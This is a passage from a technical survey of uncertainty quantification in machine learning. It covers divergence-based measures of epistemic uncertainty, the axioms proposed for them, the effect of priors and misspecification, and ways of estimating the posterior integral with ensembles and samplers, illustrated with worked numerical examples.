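Suppose the network in use gives a mole a 0.001 probability of being melanoma, and another plausible network gives it 0.3. The divergence is 0.350 nats with the network in use first, which is Schweighofer and colleagues' order, and 1.462 nats with the alternative first, which is the order that comes from the loss. If the network in use lowers its probability to one in a million, the first divergence barely changes, to 0.357, but the second rises to 3.534, and it becomes infinite if the probability reaches zero. Schweighofer and colleagues' order reacts strongly in the opposite case, when the network in use gives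 melanoma 0.3 and the alternative practically rules it out. The order that comes from the loss is therefore better for a clinic that mainly fears missing a melanoma.

There is also a case for putting the model first. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) do this in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* when comparing a model with the true probabilities. The divergence is then infinite if the model assigns positive probability to an outcome that never happens, which they liken to hallucination. They describe this order as measuring how realistic a model is, and the reverse order as measuring how correct it is.

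With the model average as the reference, mutual information is always finite, but reverse mutual information can be infinite. Alamri and colleagues give an example with three outcomes. One model assigns them probabilities ½, ½ and 0, and the other assigns ⅓ to each. If the models have equal weight, mutual information is 0.132 nats and reverse mutual information is infinite.

Alamri and colleagues trace the infinity to the geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. This mean is zero for any outcome that even one model rules out. Reverse mutual information is the spread of the models around the geometric mean plus the KL divergence from the ordinary average to the geometric one. They call this second part a systematic gap, as opposed to genuine disagreement. On input 2, the gap is zero because both averages are 0.5. When the models give 0.99 and 0.79, the gap is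 0.030 of the 0.102 nats. But the two averages can differ only if the models do, so the gap is better described as a different way of counting disagreement.

### The same spread near 50% and near certainty

Two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.79 are as far apart as two that give 0.6 and 0.4, and the variance is 0.01 for both pairs. But the mutual information is about three times as large for the first pair, at 0.062 nats against 0.020. In that pair, "no" has a probability of 1% under one model and 21% under the other, so a single "no" favours the second model by 21 to 1. With 0.6 and 0.4, either outcome favours one of the models by only 3 to 2. The first pair has the larger mutual information because a "no" would be strong evidence about which model is right.

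The difference appears as curvature in the graph of G. For log loss, the curvature at probability u is 1/[u(1 − u)], which is 4 at 0.5, about 10 at 0.89 and 101 at 0.99. For squared loss, it is 2 everywhere. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses the curvature to approximate mutual information. For each outcome, it divides the variance of the predicted probabilities by twice their mean, and adds the results. This gives 0.020 nats for predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.051 for predictions of 0.99 and 0.79. The outcome "no" contributes 0.045 of the 0.051, so the method also identifies the outcome that the models disagree about.

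Alamri and colleagues prove exact bounds. If every plausible model's probability of "yes" lies between ε and 1 − ε, then

2 × variance ≤ mutual information ≤ variance / [2ε(1 − ε)]

On input 2, ε is 0.1 and the bounds on mutual information are 0.320 and 0.889 nats. If all the predictions lie between 0.3 and 0.7, mutual information is between 2 and 2.4 times the variance, so the two measures rank inputs in nearly the same order. If predictions can reach 0.99, the upper bound is about 50 times the variance. The choice between the two measures therefore matters most when some plausible models are close to certain.

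The same paper shows that, for yes/no questions, no loss gives a measure that has two attractive properties at once, shift-invariance and an unbounded penalty for unsupported outcomes. Shift-invariance means that adding the same amount to every model's prediction leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged. The penalty is unbounded if the divergence from the model to the truth grows without limit when a model's probability for an outcome stays fixed above zero while the true probability falls towards zero.

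Shift-invariance requires the curvature of G to be the same everywhere, because otherwise a pair of nearby predictions would score differently in different places. G must then be quadratic, as it is for squared loss. The penalty, on the other hand, accumulates the curvature between the true probability t and the model's probability u:

d(u, t) = ∫ (u − s) G″(s) ds, for s from t to u

As t falls to zero, the integral can become infinite only if the area under the curvature near zero is infinite. The area under a constant is finite, so the two requirements conflict. For a model that predicts 0.5, the penalty under squared loss never exceeds 0.25, while the penalty under log loss is unbounded. The penalty can stay bounded even when the curvature becomes infinite at zero. Alamri and colleagues describe a loss whose curvature grows like one over the square root of t, and its penalty for the same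 model levels off at 0.294.

The choice of divergence depends on whether the difference between a probability of one in a hundred and one in a million matters to the user. It would matter to an insurer, but much less to someone sorting photographs.

### Numerical forecasts

For numerical forecasts, squared loss compares only the means. Epistemic uncertainty is then the variance of the candidates' means, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their variances. For the three epidemic forecasts of 1,000, 900 and 1,300 cases, each with a standard deviation of 100, the epistemic variance is about 28,900 and the aleatoric variance is 10,000. But if two models both forecast 1,000 cases, with standard deviations of 100 and 300, the epistemic variance is zero, even though the models give very different probabilities that hospitals will overflow.

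KL divergence does register that disagreement, and unlike the entropy of a numerical forecast, it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 cases has an entropy of 6.02 nats if we count single cases, but −0.88 nats if we count in thousands. With log loss, the aleatoric and total uncertainty of a numerical forecast can therefore be negative, and neither has a natural zero.

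*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives measures for numerical forecasts from a range of proper losses. One is the continuous ranked probability score, whose divergence adds up the squared differences between two forecasts' cumulative probabilities. The score accounts for both the mean and the spread, and its entropy is never negative. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, extends the approach to models that generate images, audio or text, using losses that need only samples of a model's output.

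### The axioms of Wimmer and colleagues

One way to choose among these measures is to list the properties any measure of uncertainty should have and discard the measures that lack them. Wimmer and colleagues did this for the entropy-based measures. Their axioms are about the distribution of plausible predictions at one input, which is how much posterior weight falls on each possible probability of "yes".

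| Axiom | Requirement | Does mutual information meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative | Yes |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero if all the weight is on one prediction | Yes |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest if all predictions are equally plausible | No |
| A3 | Spreading the weight out around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty (in a weaker version, does not lower them) | Yes, but Wimmer and colleagues say no |
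| A4 | Moving the mean towards equal odds, with the spread unchanged, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty (or does not lower them) | Not applicable |
| A5 | Moving the mean, with the spread unchanged, leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No |

Axiom A5, shift-invariance, requires that epistemic uncertainty stay the same when the distribution over predicted probabilities shifts without changing shape. Mutual information violates this axiom because the curvature of log loss varies with the probability. If all probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 are equally plausible, mutual information is 0.027 nats, but it rises to 0.030 nats if the range shifts to 0.45 to 0.85. Variance satisfies the axiom.

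The failure on A2 is more striking. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which many take to represent complete ignorance, mutual information is only 0.193 nats. It reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when half the weight is on 0 and half on 1, as with the red-or-green machine, whose user knows that the outcome involves no chance. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a learner in this position is less ignorant than one who finds every probability equally plausible. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

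Their claim about A3 looks mistaken. Their example moves from two equally plausible predictions, 0.45 and 0.95, to a uniform distribution over all probabilities. This shifts the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, whereas the axiom describes spreading that keeps the mean fixed. Even so, mutual information rises in the example, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. More generally, mutual information is the Jensen gap of a strictly convex function. The average of such a function rises whenever the weight spreads out around the same mean, so the gap rises too. Total uncertainty does fail the strict version of A3, because it is the entropy of the model average, which this kind of spreading leaves unchanged.

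The strict version of A3 also contradicts A2. If we start with the uniform distribution and replace each probability u by 1 with chance u and by 0 otherwise, the replacements for each u still average to u. This spreads the weight out around the same mean, leaving half on 0 and half on 1. Under the strict version of A3, epistemic uncertainty must rise, but under A2 it was already at its maximum. No measure can satisfy both, so failing A2 isn't enough by itself to disqualify a measure.

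Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two kinds of uncertainty should be added. Before a learner has seen any data, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their highest. If they share the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the outcome is random. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

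Their experiments used ensembles of ten networks, among other methods. When they shrank images of handwritten digits to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed close to zero. The choice of divergence probably doesn't explain this, because if ten similarly trained networks make the same prediction, every divergence between them is zero. In the same test, epistemic uncertainty did rise at the lowest resolutions when they sampled models in another way.

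In reply to the critique, Schweighofer and colleagues found that the expected pairwise KL divergence behaves more sensibly on Wimmer and colleagues' examples. But it does not satisfy A2 either, since it gives 0.5 nats for the uniform distribution and infinity for the half-and-half case. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds with measures that treat each outcome as a separate yes/no question, including a variance-based one that satisfies A5. For numerical forecasts, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures that satisfy an adapted list of axioms, but with only the weak version of the axiom about spreading.

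Alamri and colleagues reject the search itself. In their view, uncertainty measures follow from a model and a loss, so an axiom about the measure is a constraint on the loss. Requiring A5, for example, means choosing squared loss and giving up the unbounded penalty. This seems right about A5, but it is a weaker answer to A2, because the objection that conflict is not the same as ignorance applies to every Jensen gap, whatever the loss. Wimmer and colleagues themselves suspect that the problem starts earlier, with using a uniform distribution to represent ignorance. That distribution is the same for a learner who knows nothing and for one who knows that all the probabilities are equally common.

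### Letting the task decide

If no measure is best in general, one can choose the measure according to the user's loss. Hofman and colleagues argue for this approach and test it on three tasks.

The first was selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases it is least uncertain about. They prove that the best order is by expected loss, lowest first. A learner's own estimate of that expected loss is its total uncertainty, measured with the same loss that scores the answers. In a test with a set of decision trees predicting forest cover type, the matching loss gave the best order each time, and the advantage was largest for zero-one loss. The result is close to true by definition, and it depends on the posterior being accurate. It also concerns total uncertainty, so it gives little guidance on which divergence to use for the epistemic part.

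The second task, active learning, does bear on the epistemic part. It was scored by zero-one loss, the share of wrong answers, and epistemic uncertainty based on zero-one loss needed the fewest labels on all the image collections they show. This fits the idea of matching, since a label improves accuracy most when plausible models favour different answers. The earlier test by Schweighofer and colleagues, in which mutual information did best, compared only measures based on entropy and KL divergence.

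The third task, which has no obvious loss to match, was to recognise foreign images, meaning images from a different source than the training data. Hofman and colleagues used three ways of sampling models. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on three other collections. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random foreign image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the results for ensembles.

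| Foreign images | Log loss | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects of other classes) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Log loss came first in all nine comparisons, leading Brier loss by at most 0.013 and zero-one loss by 0.037 to 0.134. On this task, using a strictly proper loss mattered much more than choosing between log loss and Brier loss.

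A user can also match the divergence to the loss used in training. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025) derives a family of measures by decomposing the expected loss and using the posterior in place of the unknown truth. An earlier version, *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024), reports tests with ensembles of 20 networks trained on different losses. Results for finding both foreign images and wrong answers were consistently good when the measure used the training loss, but sometimes poor when it used a different one. This supports using the training loss if the user has no other reason to choose, although it doesn't show that the training loss is the one the user cares about.

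Even with matching losses, epistemic uncertainty was not always the best score for finding foreign images. Kotelevskii and Panov compared it with aleatoric uncertainty. On blurred photographs, whose correct labels had not changed, epistemic uncertainty had the higher AUROC, at 0.878 against 0.844 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.776 against 0.714 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. But when the CIFAR-100 networks were tested on house numbers, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.740, against 0.849 for aleatoric uncertainty.

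Their explanation suggests that every measure derived from a loss is limited to cases where the possible outcomes have true probabilities, because excess loss compares a forecast with those probabilities. They exist for a blurred photograph of a dog. But if a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog is given a photograph of a pigeon, there is no true probability of "cat" to compare its forecast with, and choosing a different divergence doesn't supply one.

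## Which models the posterior counts as plausible

Whichever divergence we use, the integral measures disagreement only among models that the analyst included and the training data did not rule out. How much these models disagree about an input depends mostly on the training examples when the input is close to them, and largely on the prior and the choice of model class when it is far away.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a thought experiment with only two candidate models, g and h, which make different predictions at every input. The data come from g, but only from a limited range of inputs. Suppose g always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, h always gives it 0.1, and their priors are equal. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of g by 9, and each "no" divides them by 9, so after nine "yes" outcomes and one "no"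 the odds are about 43 million to one. Mutual information is then practically zero at every input, including those far outside the range of the data.

This is the right answer if either g or h must hold everywhere. But a third candidate could predict 0.9 inside the range and 0.1 outside it. It would fit the data exactly as well as g, so the ratio of their posteriors would stay at the ratio of their priors, no matter how many examples arrive. With the same training data, mutual information outside the range stays at 0.368 nats if those priors are equal, 0.017 nats if the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of g, and zero if the analyst never considered the third candidate.

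### Priors and unfamiliar inputs

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed setting. In 2021, D'Angelo and Henning questioned many researchers' assumption that the plausible settings would agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. To test the posterior itself and not errors in estimating it, they used infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions for which we can compute the posterior exactly. Its kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs.

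For the widely used RBF kernel, this covariance depends only on the distance between the inputs. With a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a single noise-free observation, the posterior variance at distance r from the observation is

1 − exp(−r²)

Epistemic uncertainty is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 from the data, 0.63 at 1, and almost exactly 1 at 3. It starts high everywhere and falls only near data, so a high value indicates an unfamiliar input.

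Most neural networks do not correspond to this kernel. D'Angelo and Henning examined networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The prior variance of these networks varies between inputs, and the covariance did not behave like a measure of distance. On a toy problem with two clusters of data, the networks' uncertainty did not follow the location of the data. Sampling the parameters of networks of ordinary width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, gave similar results. In another test, two priors over the weights of the same network both produced good fits but very different uncertainties away from the data.

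A prior that is uncertain about everything unfamiliar can also make predictions less accurate. D'Angelo and Henning generated data from a repeating pattern and compared the RBF kernel with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had the lower squared error on withheld data, 0.014 against 0.029, but its uncertainty stayed low far from the training inputs. Under that prior, a noise-free observation fixes the function's value one period away and a thousand periods away. The low uncertainty is justified if the pattern continues outside the training range but overconfident if it stops, and data from inside that range cannot show whether it continues.

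### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Far from the data, a prior can also cause too much disagreement. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled networks from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and averaged their predictions. They compared this model average with a single network trained in the usual way, by finding one good fit while penalising large weights. For a 20-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the model average was over 5% more accurate on ordinary test images. On heavily pixelated versions, it was right only 44% of the time, against 69% for the single network.

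Their explanation is easiest to follow with handwritten digits. In the standard collection, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is always zero. The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and zero times any weight is zero. The weight v on a corner pixel therefore has no effect on how well the network fits the training data. If the prior treats v as independent of the other parameters, Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged:

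p(v | D) = p(v)

When a corner pixel lights up in use, each plausible network multiplies its value by a different random number and passes the result to the next layer. The usual training method avoids this problem because its penalty on large weights pushes v to zero, so the network ignores the pixel. An ensemble of networks trained this way also ignores it.

The argument extends from black corners to any fixed weighted sum of the pixels that has the same value in every training image. The matching combination of weights also keeps its prior distribution. Random noise tends to break such regularities, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. This fits the results, since the model average did badly on noisy images and was most competitive on shifted and rotated digits. On digits with fog or changed brightness, one version of the model average did no better than guessing,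 while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

High epistemic uncertainty on these images would be an accurate warning that the model average is unreliable there. But the size of that uncertainty depends on a prior over weights that was not chosen with corner pixels in mind. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs vary little. With this prior, the model average performed about as well as ensembles on many of the altered images, but it still did worse than a single network when the contrast changed.

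With this prior, most of the plausible networks ignore a feature that never varied in training. That is sensible for a stray bright pixel in the corner of a digit image, but it would be a serious mistake if the feature mattered. The training data cannot show whether the feature matters.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, took the opposite approach and tried to raise uncertainty when such a feature starts to vary. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the posterior is the same for every new input. Slavutsky and Blei make the prior depend on the new input, so each prediction has its own posterior. For a yes/no question, their formula multiplies the prior weight of each parameter setting by u(1 − u), where u is the probability of "yes" under that setting at the new input. This factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.09 for a prediction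 of 0.9 or 0.1.

They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under covariate shift. However, the formula moves weight towards models with high-entropy predictions, and the integral counts that entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose three equally plausible models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The extra factor lowers mutual information from 0.245 to 0.154 nats, while total uncertainty stays at 0.693 nats. The method may therefore improve predictions without making disagreement between models a better sign that a prediction is unreliable.

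### An uncertainty that more training data cannot reduce

The hidden-bit example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* is an extreme case of a feature that never varies in training. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1, but all the training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which is "yes" or "no" with equal prior probability. The task is to predict a label in region 1.

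There are two candidate models, one for each value of J. Both give n training labels the same probability, (½)ⁿ, so each keeps a posterior of one half. In region 1, the first predicts "yes" and the second predicts "no", both with certainty. As with the red-or-green machine, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whether there are ten training examples or ten million. A single observation from region 1 reveals J and reduces the mutual information to zero.

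*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* also analyses a version with noise. Suppose the two models predict 0.9 and 0.1 in region 1, as on input 2. Mutual information is then 0.368 nats, and training examples from region 0 do not change it. One observation from region 1 reduces it to 0.146 nats, and a second reduces it to 0.083 nats on average.

The problem can also arise when training examples rarely come from region 1. If one example in a thousand comes from there, and labels in that region have no noise, the expected mutual information after n examples is 0.693 × 0.999ⁿ. This is still 0.255 nats after a thousand examples but negligible after ten thousand. When the number of training examples is fixed, a very rare region therefore leaves almost as much expected mutual information as an absent one.

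New data can create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that a hidden switch and an outcome are independent coin flips, and that a sensor reports only whether the two match. Before anyone reads the sensor, knowing the switch would not help to predict the outcome, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the outcome are aleatoric. After the reading, knowing the switch would determine the outcome, so all 0.693 nats are epistemic. The paper proves that when familiar data cannot distinguish the candidate models, adding more of that data never lowers the mutual information at a distant input and usually raises it. In one numerical test, it rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32.

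If we define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more examples from the training distribution would remove, the 0.693 nats in the two-region example would have to be aleatoric, even though neither model involves any chance. This definition is therefore inconsistent with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Defenders of the definition can reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Several accounts already qualify the definition in similar ways. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) states that the reduction is guaranteed only with unlimited data that cover the input space well enough and a learner with enough capacity. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts uncertainty as epistemic if more data, improved modelling or better theory could reduce it.

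The reply works, but it makes reducibility depend on what data an analyst can collect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* accepts it on those terms and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from another source would. It adds that common practice often relies on the narrower meaning anyway, in which "reducible" means reducible with more of the same data. For example, researchers validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and active learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more labels from the same source. The paper also proves that ensembles can miss the uncertainty in the two-region example.

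Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a Bayesian model. They define reducible uncertainty as the expected reduction in uncertainty from unlimited new data. Calculating it requires a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. In the two-region example, the expected reduction is zero if the policy samples only region 0 and 0.693 nats if it samples region 1.

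They treat mutual information as an estimate of this reduction, and the estimate can be poor when data are scarce. If every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is 0.193 nats. But unlimited data would reduce the entropy of the prediction by 0.637 nats if the true probability is 0.99, and by nothing if it is 0.5. Mutual information is the average reduction over all probabilities from 0 to 1.

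Alamri and colleagues suggest asking which resource would reduce uncertainty, and besides data they include computing power and a richer model class. The model class matters most when it contains no correct model.

### When every plausible model is wrong

Statisticians call a model class misspecified if none of its members is the true model. Suppose a treatment works for 90% of patients with one form of a gene and 10% of patients with the other, and that the two forms are equally common. An analyst knows each patient's form but uses a class of models that ignores it, so every model predicts the same chance of success for all patients. After 1,000 patients, about half of whom recovered, nearly all the posterior weight is on models that predict a chance close to 0.5. The mutual information is about 0.0005 nats, but predicting 0.5 for every patient gives an expected surprise 0.368 nats higher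 per patient than predicting 0.9 or 0.1 according to the gene.

The integral does not capture this loss because all the candidates are wrong in the same way. The mean entropy of their predictions is close to 0.693 nats, so the analyst would conclude that the outcome is mostly chance. Data from more patients would only strengthen that impression by bringing the candidates closer together.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* defines a target that includes the missing loss. It starts from regret, which is a predictor's expected loss at an input minus that of the best possible predictor. Regret depends on the true function, which is unknown, so the paper averages it over a reference posterior. This is the distribution over possible true functions given the sample, when the prior and the noise model are both correct.

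Write p_f for the prediction of a possible true function f, r̄ for the average of these predictions under the reference posterior, and q for the prediction in use. If d is the divergence that belongs to the loss, the expected regret is

E_f d(p_f, q) = E_f d(p_f, r̄) + d(r̄, q)

The first term on the right is the spread of the plausible true functions. The second, which the paper calls the deployment gap, is the divergence from their average to the prediction in use. The average divergence from the candidates to any fixed prediction splits in the same way, but this equation uses the reference posterior instead of the learner's own. With squared loss, the first term is a variance and the second is the squared distance between the mean and the prediction in use.

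In the treatment example, a reference posterior that accounts for the gene would put the chance of success near 0.9 for patients with the favourable form. After 500 such patients, its spread is about 0.001 nats and the deployment gap is about 0.368 nats. The expected regret is therefore almost entirely deployment gap, which the analyst's mutual information of 0.0005 nats does not include. The learner's spread equals the expected regret only if it matches the reference posterior's spread and the learner's prediction equals the reference average.

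Another option is to define epistemic uncertainty as the actual regret against the true function. This accounts for misspecification, but it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. If a predictor happens to be right in a region where it had no data, its actual regret there is zero, even though the sample gives no grounds for confidence. The expected regret stays high, because many other functions also fit the data.

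### The distance between the model and reality

Alamri and colleagues capture the same kind of failure in a term they call grounding, the divergence from the model average to the true distribution. They draw outcomes from a model in the posterior and evaluate the true distribution as if it were a forecast of those outcomes. With log loss, the expected loss is

KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + mutual information + mean entropy of the candidates

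where p* is the true prediction. For the patients with the favourable gene, grounding is 0.511 nats. The deployment gap was 0.368, mainly because it has the arguments of the KL divergence in the other order.

The deployment gap compares a predictor with the best prediction anyone could make from the same data, while grounding compares it with the truth. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of heads, but nobody has tossed it or has reason to expect a bias. A prediction of 0.5 then has a deployment gap of zero and a grounding term of 0.511 nats. The deployment gap is better for judging whether a learner used its data well, and grounding for judging whether its prediction is right. An ordinary user can't calculate either one without access to the reference posterior or the true distribution.

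Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that uncertainty alone does not establish whether a model deserves trust. The entropy of a prediction assumes that outcomes follow that prediction, and no calculation inside the model can confirm that they do. If the true chance of "yes" is 0.7, predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same entropy, but the second diverges from the truth by 0.339 nats. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that users need to check predictions against an external source, such as recorded outcomes or expert judgements.

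The argument applies to disagreement as well as to entropy, as the treatment example shows. An uncertainty measure can still be useful if it tends to be higher on inputs where the predictor does badly, but someone has to establish that by experiment for each kind of model and data.

Alamri and colleagues simulated a classification problem with a curved boundary between two classes and known true probabilities. They first trained a neural network flexible enough to represent the boundary. With few training examples, its predictions were overconfident and far from the truth. As the training set grew, the predictions became both less confident and more accurate, so a user who judged the network by its confidence alone would have thought it was getting worse.

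A model that could draw only straight boundaries improved with more data up to a point, but it remained less certain than the true probabilities warranted. A user would probably attribute this excess uncertainty to noise in the data. Networks with only one or two hidden units had the same problem even with 20,000 examples, but wider networks did not. With only 200 examples, however, the widest networks were overconfident. Predictions were closest to the truth at an intermediate width, which was not the width with the least uncertainty.

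### Comparing estimates with the expected regret

Testing how well existing methods estimate epistemic uncertainty requires problems with a known reference posterior. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* builds such problems from 13 real tabular datasets. It keeps the real inputs but replaces the outcomes with numbers generated from a known prior and a known type of noise. Combining the datasets with three families of priors, four types of noise and two patterns of data coverage gives 312 tasks, each repeated ten times.

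They ran 17 methods on these tasks, including Gaussian processes, ensembles of decision trees and several kinds of neural network. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true values, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, defined as expected regret under squared loss, and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

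Even the best methods often ranked two inputs in the wrong order of uncertainty. The two best were a Gaussian process model and a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. The two worst were networks trained to output their epistemic uncertainty directly.

Every method's estimates matched the variance of the reference posterior better than they matched the expected regret, as we would expect of measures that capture spread but not the deployment gap. Methods also did somewhat better when the true functions came from a prior like their own, though the best and worst methods were the same under all three families.

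These results cover only numerical forecasts. The neural networks used as priors were small, which may have favoured smooth functions. Real data may be harder, because the benchmark generates every outcome from a function and a noise model of known form. Rank correlation ignores scale, so a method could score well even if its values were a hundred times too small.

One cause of poor estimates is that a network can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. A last layer that receives only this representation cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, partly fixed this in these tests by helping the networks preserve distances between inputs. It raised the estimates' correlation with expected regret by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single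 network's representation. It made no difference for ensembles, whose uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks.

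## Estimating the integral with ensembles and other samples

For an epidemic model with a single infection rate, we can estimate the integral by trying a hundred rates, multiplying the posterior weight of each by its divergence from the reference, and adding up the results. This becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows. With ten values for each parameter, a model with 100 parameters has 10¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and modern networks have millions of parameters or more. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, note that the integral has no closed formula for neural networks either. We can't compute even the posterior density of one network, because the divisor p(D) in Bayes' rule is itself an integral over all parameter settings.

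### The Monte Carlo estimator

The usual solution is to draw S models at random from the posterior and average their divergences:

EU(x) ≈ (1/S) × Σ d(p_ref, p_s)

The sum runs over the S sampled models, and p_s is the prediction of model s. The posterior weight no longer appears because a model with twice the weight is sampled twice as often. Wang, Wang and colleagues confirm in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that researchers in practice give every sampled prediction the same weight, whichever method produced it. The typical error is proportional to 1/√S, so halving it takes four times as many models.

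The estimator works badly when few models disagree with the rest. Suppose that models with 99% of the posterior give "yes" a probability of 0.99, and that the remaining 1% give it 0.01. If the reference prediction is 0.99, the majority contributes nothing to the integral. Each model in the remaining 1% has a divergence of 4.503 nats, so the integral is 0.01 × 4.503 = 0.045 nats.

Ten draws include no dissenters with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, and the estimate is then zero. If exactly one of the ten is a dissenter, which happens 9% of the time, the estimate is 0.45 nats, ten times the true value of 0.045. The estimate is correct on average, but no set of ten draws gives a value close to the true one. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one dissenter, and 9,900 to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the true value.

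Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve the problem, because people normally draw their models once and use the same ten for every input. If those ten include none of the models that disagree with the rest, the estimate is zero on every input where only those models disagree. One remedy is importance sampling, which means deliberately looking for such models and correcting the estimate for having done so.

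### Four ways of drawing models

So far we have assumed that we can draw models from the posterior, but this is difficult for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to doing it. It treats the network's parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which low ground means high posterior density. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, records where it ends up and repeats the process. It only compares the posterior density at different positions, so the unknown p(D) cancels out. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it records positions in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

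This method takes an enormous amount of computation because every small step requires a calculation over the whole training set. For a 20-layer network and CIFAR-10 photographs, Izmailov and colleagues needed 70,248 steps per sample and spread the work over 512 specialised chips. Their three runs produced 720 usable samples and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

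Even then, nobody can be certain that the particle has visited every important region. The three runs clearly differed on some parameters, but for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, a standard check showed hardly more variation between the runs than within each run. This is reassuring because the integral depends on predictions and not on parameters, although all three runs could still have missed the same region.

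Some samplers reduce computation by using a random part of the training data at each step, which makes the samples less accurate. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling has nevertheless become practical for networks with millions of parameters. Once ordinary training has supplied a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Prediction can then take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, because every stored sample has to process every new input. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic compute budget.

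Sampling can still be worth the extra computation. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares sampling with ordinary ensembles on the small ionosphere dataset. Sampling from one starting network took about eight times as long as training an ordinary ensemble member, but it gave an average surprise of 0.154 nats on test data. An ensemble of 8,000 ordinary networks had an average surprise of 0.292 nats, despite using nearly a thousand times as much computation as sampling. The test measured the quality of the averaged prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about the estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

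The Laplace approximation takes far less computation. It starts from one trained network, at a peak of the posterior, and measures how steeply the posterior falls away from there. It then replaces the whole posterior with a bell curve of matching width. *laplax* (2025), which introduces a software package for the method, describes it as an efficient addition to an already trained network. For a network with a million parameters, fully describing the steepness requires a table with a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify the table or apply the method only to the network's last layer, as Gillis and Trappenberg explain.

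A bell curve can have the wrong shape for the posterior. Suppose every probability of "yes" was equally plausible at first, and we then saw nine "yes" outcomes and one "no". The posterior peaks at 0.9, and the matching bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.095, so it puts about 15% of its weight on probabilities above 1.

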